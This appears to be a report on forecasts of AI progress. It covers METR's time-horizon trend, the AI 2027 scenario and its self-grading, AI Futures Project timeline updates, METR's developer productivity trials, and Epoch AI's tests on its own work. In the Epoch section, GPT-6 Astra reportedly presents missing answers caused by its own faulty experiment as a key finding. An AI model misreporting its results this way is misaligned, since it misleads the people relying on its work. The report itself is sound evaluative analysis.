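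If the horizon is now 40 hours, doubling every seven months from November 2026 gives about 5,100 hours in December 2030, or two and a half working years. Doubling every 3.6 months gives about 500,000 hours, or 250 working years. A year of new data has raised the low forecast, but the two forecasts are now further apart because the shorter doubling time is 3.6 months instead of the four months in the original comparison.

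### Exponential, S-curve or something faster

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, with its midpoint in June 2025, has failed as a forecast. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks. The curve could at most double from its midpoint, so a ceiling much above seven hours would be hard to fit, but the whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview is above seven hours. The failure is consistent with their warning that such forecasts are fragile. Their model of successive techniques put the midpoint for reasoning training in June 2026. METR's November figures don't show a slowdown after that date, but five months of rough measurements could easily miss one.

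METR still doesn't fit an S-curve to its time-horizon data, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the ceiling that the curve predicts.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do anything a person can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. METR considers this a good argument but says there is little data on what such growth would look like. In METR's original paper, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date. That comparison covered models only up to March 2025.

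Small differences in the curve's shape are hard to see at first. Suppose the horizon starts at 4.82 hours in November 2025 and first doubles in four months. Each later doubling could take as long as the one before, 10% longer, or 10% less time.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 32 hours | 4,100 hours (2 working years) |
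| The same time | 39 hours | 188,000 hours (94 working years) |
| 10% less than the last | 50 hours | Infinite from March 2029 |

METR's intervals have typically run from half the estimate to double it, so a measurement of 40 hours is compatible with all three paths. The AI Futures Project's timelines model has a similar parameter, and METR notes that changing it can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

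The trend's shape also depends on whether human time is a good scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

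This may explain some of the acceleration after 2023. On the revised tasks, the GPT-4 versions had horizons of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, so models passed through the easier part of the scale in those two years. It can't explain the later climb from one hour to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which was all on the harder part of the scale. That climb took about a year, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

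Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found faster progress on three measures. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answer. This result supports the faster doubling time for METR's software tasks but gives little reason to expect it on other kinds of tasks.

### How far a single horizon can move

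In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR then tried other reasonable choices, most of which lowered recent horizons further. Claude Opus 4.6, which started at 12 hours, was the most sensitive.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
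|---|---|
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Roughly 7 to 9 hours |

In the first row, a better record produces a shorter horizon, which looks paradoxical. This happens because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can be fitted to those failures only by making it shallower. A shallower curve also predicts more success on longer tasks, which moves the 50% point to a longer task length. METR has few tasks long enough to counteract this.

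The second row depends mainly on the five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on several of them than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. The high scores therefore seem genuine, but they show how much a few tasks can affect the result.

For the third row, METR compared people's times on the same tasks and found that 80% of individual timings were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably those whose lengths METR has overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the best models. The size of this effect is very uncertain. Correcting for it might not reduce those horizons at all or might reduce them by 60%, and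 METR can't rule out either.

Critics have focused on the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had very few tasks between two and four hours long, and that many of these were cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise a model's time horizon by training it for such contests, without improving its general ability. METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, larger than any of the statistical choices.

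The doubling time is much less uncertain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the horizons are too high by the same factor, the slope doesn't change. But lengthening a four-month doubling time by just 10% cuts the December 2030 forecast from 188,000 hours to 72,000, and shortening it by 10% raises the forecast to about 600,000. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them faster. This could change the slope, and only METR has the data to check it.

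### Too long or too short?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

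Those multiples use METR horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, not measured directly by METR, and the conversion adds another source of error. Still, a factor of more than 30 is too large for conversion error alone to explain, and it is in the direction METR would expect. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

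On METR's own tasks, the 80% horizons are more likely to be too short than too long. The overly shallow curves that lengthen the 50% horizon also shorten the 80% horizon, and alternative curves raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% for recent models. The two horizons are also not independent measurements, because METR calculates both from the same two fitted numbers. Correcting the 80% horizon upwards would widen the gap that Naam describes.

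*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's standard is too strict, because people fail long tasks too. If skilled people complete only 40% of the 16-hour tasks they attempt, a model that completes 45% outperforms them, but its 50% horizon is still below 16 hours. The post therefore compares models with people's success rates at each task length, and projects that models will match people at all lengths around 2026 or 2027. METR gives these success rates little weight because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and someone who gives up because the pay isn't worth it reveals little about how hard the task is.

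A horizon defined by human success rates can also become absurdly long, because it goes to infinity when a model matches people on all tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports one such value, which equals several million working years. A commenter objected that a method that gives this result must have the wrong parameters or be wrong altogether.

A more modest reason to think METR's horizons are too short is that METR bases a task's length only on successful attempts, ignoring people who worked for hours without finishing. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. An increase of this size would roughly cancel the 25% to 40% reduction that METR estimated for errors in task lengths.

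### What a year-long horizon would mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. Models usually finish much sooner, so a 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that an AI works alone for a year. METR's tasks require no background knowledge of a particular workplace, so the person being timed is closer to a new employee or freelancer than to someone who already knows the project.

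The figure would apply to software and similar research, not to work in general. When METR used the same method in other fields, it found that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen, compared with around two hours for software.

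Work that requires judgement is harder to place on the time-horizon scale. METR's November 2026 update included some of this work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

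An employer also couldn't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. The time a model saves also depends on how long people spend instructing it and checking its work. METR has studied this separately in trials with programmers.

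It isn't clear what very long time horizons mean. Most projects that take a person months involve working with other people, but METR designed the tasks behind the trend to be self-contained. METR says that if a model had a three-year horizon, nobody could tell from these tasks whether it would need regular feedback from a manager. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

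Cotra doubts that many year-long tasks exist in this sense. Debugging one program is difficult to divide between people, but teams routinely divide projects that would take one person months or years. If most large software projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of almost any size, with some copies of the model planning and others doing the parts. The difference between the 2030 forecasts of one working year and 94 working years would then matter much less in practice. Cotra expects that this probably won't fully work, because somebody has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it, and planning a six-month project might itself be a two-month task.

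## The AI 2027 scenario and its first results

The AI Futures Project used METR's time-horizon trend in a much bolder forecast, in which AI takes over AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable in 2025 and take on more of its coding in 2026. During 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost all mental work. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

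AI 2027 includes many dated figures, which makes it easier to check than most stories about the future. When its authors graded the figures for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted. By November 2026 they believed AI was speeding up research earlier than it had in the scenario.

### A scenario, a median and a most likely year

A scenario describes one course of events in detail, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed.

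The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the events they describe, or close to it. The median, the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened, can be later than the most likely year. Suppose someone gives a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, with only an 18% chance, but the median is the end of 2029. Forecasts of AI milestones are often lopsided in this way, because a milestone can come decades late but only a few years early.

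The lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median close to the scenario's dates when the writing began, but moved it to a later date before publication. Lifland's median for full automation of coding was 2030. Several newspapers later compared the scenario's most likely year with the group's newer medians, which exaggerates how far the group had pushed back its forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected this error.

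### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The story depends on the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in early 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does all the coding in AI research, though it need not choose which experiments to run. The company developing it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

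Their first method extends the time-horizon trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and continues the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies may have better models than they have released.

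Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long a horizon was enough. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 working months, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work, but he required a longer one on METR's tasks because they are easier than real work of the same length.

The second method starts with RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems that Epoch AI also used. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to the record scores on five of its seven problems. The curve suggested that AI would reach their saturation score of 1.5 in 2026. They then estimated how much more progress AI would need to handle real work at an AI company. The table gives their median estimates, and those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch, in months of progress at the speed of 2024.

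| Gap between RE-Bench and real work | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
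| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's total is more than twice Jurkovic's, and much of the difference comes from the estimates for large codebases and vague goals. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge they had good data only for task length, cost and speed, and estimated the other gaps much less rigorously.

The model converts these months into calendar time on the assumption that AI speeds up research as it improves. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a bug in this step. In their example, AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end. Halfway through, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug shifted the model's median by about nine months.

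These were the resulting medians for a superhuman coder in April 2025, with 80% intervals:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

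Within five weeks, Lifland had revised both models in response to feedback, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The first method's results depend most on whether the doubling time shrinks. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They pointed out that the trend had already sped up in 2024, and argued that, at least for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

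With these numbers the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65 and the fourth 3.28. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 - 0.9^n) / (1 - 0.9) months.

As n grows, this total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025. The next table shows when the horizon reaches three of the levels the authors considered. It leaves out their other adjustments and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

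| Horizon required | Doublings | Constant 4.5 months | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 | March 2031 |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 | March 2039 |
| 1,200 working years | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 | September 2055 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the authors' huge disagreement about the required horizon matters little, since the dates in that column span only a year. The starting horizon hardly matters either. If models had begun at one second instead of 15 minutes, they would reach a horizon of ten working years only five months later.

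The projection depends mainly on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If each is 5% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2032, and if each is 15% shorter, in September 2027. These rates are hard to tell apart in early data, because the first three doublings take 12.2 months if each is 10% shorter and 13.5 months if they are all equal.

Outside critics criticized this curve in 2025. The authors accepted some of the objections and changed the model, but maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better forecast. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to *Timelines Forecast*, conceding that the forecast relies heavily on intuition and arguing that this is unavoidable with so little evidence.

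### The authors' grades for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates a pace for each measurable prediction. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted, and the record did not pass 85% until 2026. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualized revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

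Progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including the prediction that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but struggle to get many people to use them. The authors concede that some of these were easy. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now estimate the lead at two months at most.

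The overall figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors reasonably chose to average by category instead, because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress.

In the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by the measured pace of 65% puts the start and end at 32 and 51 months, in December 2027 and July 2029. The authors gave the range as late 2027 to mid-2029, then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Using the median grade of 84% instead gives May 2027 to July 2028, so the weighting alone shifts the start by seven months. The method also assumes that a pace measured over less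 than a year will persist through a period when progress in the scenario speeds up sharply.

### The December 2025 model

The later adjustment came from the AI Futures Model, which replaced both earlier methods in December 2025. The model first estimates when AI will automate coding. It then estimates how quickly AI will acquire "research taste" (the judgement needed to choose and interpret experiments), and finally how fast automated research will improve itself.

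The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The group attributed most of this shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, not to new evidence about AI.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Part of the gap came from different parameter values, but in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the disagreement, Lifland guesses that the biggest remaining difference is intuition. Kokotajlo feels that extending the progress of coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

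METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, uses eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. It praises the larger model's ambition but warns that complexity makes a model harder to understand and more likely to fit past data without predicting the future. Its main criticism is again of shrinking doublings, because the date of the Automated Coder depends so heavily on that one parameter.

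The AI Futures Project largely agreed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". One was that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

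The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

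### Shorter forecasts in 2026

The medians moved earlier throughout 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
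| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August update also raised its grade for the scenario, putting actual progress at between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But the new grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped old predictions, including the failed benchmark forecast for mid-2025. It also recorded new misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the leading companies' security was weaker than the scenario depicted.

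A larger revision followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, and in August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

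Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The authors responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Those simulations were among the model's most extreme, and the authors could not firmly explain why its forecast had been so far off. They also used simpler extrapolations, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

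The estimate behind the revision is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Measured by time horizons, progress is behind the scenario, although METR has changed its tasks since the forecast. The 2025 model's central trajectory had 80% horizons of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The figure of about one week reported in November is most likely a 50% horizon, in which case the 80% horizon would be even shorter.

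Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests another reason Anthropic may have accelerated, which is that it gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. In one published model, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also objects that evidence about AI research is of little use for predicting the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field, which may require data that is slow to collect.

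In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the shorter timelines a move in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless development were deliberately slowed.

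## Trials and forecasts of AI's effect on programmers' work

Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 in August 2026, but this was a personal estimate. METR has run two randomized trials to measure how much AI speeds programmers up. In the first, AI made experienced programmers slower, although they and two groups of experts had expected it to make them faster. METR considers the result of the second trial unreliable because too many programmers avoided working without AI.

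### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which involved 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.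 The developers earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) - 1,

so an S of -50% would mean that tasks took half as long, an uplift of 2.

| | Change in time (S) | Approximate uplift |
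|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | -24% | 1.3 |
| Forecast of 34 economics experts | -39% | 1.6 |
| Forecast of 54 machine-learning experts | -38% | 1.6 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | -20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is very uncertain. The raw slowdown was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it down because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder.

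The experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR paid them more for accurate forecasts. They had some reason for optimism, since earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. Earlier studies of real work had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without any gain in productivity.

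The developers predicted fairly well how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, both beforehand and after using it for months. This is a reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

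- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI didn't know the unwritten facts and habits that experienced contributors rely on.

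The researchers found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown. An unfamiliar editor was not the cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. The models were not out of date, since most developers used some of the best available at the time.

The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or missing. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean they took on more than the task required. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The study had only 16 developers, so comparisons between subgroups are suggestive at best.

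Becker and colleagues did not generalize the slowdown to all programming. They thought that AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help even in the setting they studied.

### The follow-up

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval -38% to +9%), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (-15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result by itself rules out that AI made no difference.

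METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save half the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. The average saving across all ten is 18.5%. If the developer submits only the seven to a trial, because doing any of the other three by hand would be too painful, the measured saving would be 5%.

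METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Measuring how long tasks took also became harder, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to account for the tasks and people missing from the experiment. Using assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%. That is well short of a doubling, though the estimate is for the tools of late 2025.

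METR listed several ways to fix the design, including shorter experiments, better pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. Its next study, however, was a survey that ran from February to April 2026 and asked 349 technical workers for their own estimates. METR (2026) noted that the most relevant experiments other than its own two mostly dated from 2024 or earlier.

In a METR survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

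On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025, but it involved different people and measured a different quantity. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 is in line with what programmers believe, but no trial has confirmed it.

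### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

A forecast about the use of AI in programming turned out very differently from the forecasts about its effect on speed. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months (by September 2025 at the latest), and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve.

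For code in general, the forecast was wrong. In January 2026, AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). At Anthropic, estimates vary with the source and with what counts as code. Seven months after the forecast, Amodei said that it had come true there, but Redwood Research doubted this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* In January, the head of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, said publicly that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Yet the share for May was only a little over 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure covers code merged into the production codebase, the software that the company runs. Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code count as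 well, The Decoder reports.

The most formal figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which the financial news site 金融界 summarized in Chinese in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). According to the filing, Claude accounted for more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. By that measure, the forecast came true at one leading AI company a year after the deadline.

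The percentage of code written by AI can rise without anyone's work getting faster. If a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an AI adds 900 lines that nobody would otherwise have written, the AI's share is 90%, whether or not the extra lines are useful.

When AI writes code for a programmer, the time saved is limited by how much of the job was writing code. Suppose a programmer spends 30 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that. This saves 27 hours, so the same work takes 73 hours, an uplift of 1.37. But the programmer also has to instruct the AI and check its code. The gain disappears if that takes 27 hours, and if it takes 46, the job takes 119 hours, the same 19% slowdown as in METR's first trial.

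The amount of code is no better as a measure of speed. The filing also says that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder reports a factor of eight for the second quarter. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, and it is hard to believe that useful work grew that much. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic itself estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which is also far below Claude's share of the code.

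### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Another way to measure usefulness is to give models an organization's real tasks and judge the results as a manager would. Epoch AI published a test of this kind on 17 November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Less than a week earlier, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on that index with a score of 174.

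An October round with slightly older models consisted of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met all of its requirements, and it would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

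One of the failures could easily have misled a reader. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

A score of 65% may overstate how close AI is to doing these jobs, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. But the strict standard misses some of their usefulness, since a flawed draft can still save time. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the average score down. In an earlier attempt to automate the job of one Epoch AI researcher, Anson Ho, AI failed every task, but Ho forecast that by the end of the decade it would no longer fail all of them.

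### Why benchmark scores overstate usefulness

Much of the gap comes from unclear requirements. SWE-bench tasks start from a written issue, but people at work often have to find out what the result should look like. The models in Epoch AI's October test did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

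The developers in METR's first trial said that AI did worse in large and complex projects. Much of what a programmer needs to know about such projects isn't written down, and a change has to fit decisions that other people made years ago. Newer models can work on much larger projects, so this problem has probably shrunk since early 2025.

Review is becoming a bigger obstacle as AI writes more code, and writing code faster helps little if the code then waits to be checked. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected automatically from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per submitted change had all grown several times faster than their output. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that build success rates, which show how often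 new code can be assembled into a working program, have fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Neither source compares randomly chosen groups, so AI may not be the only cause.

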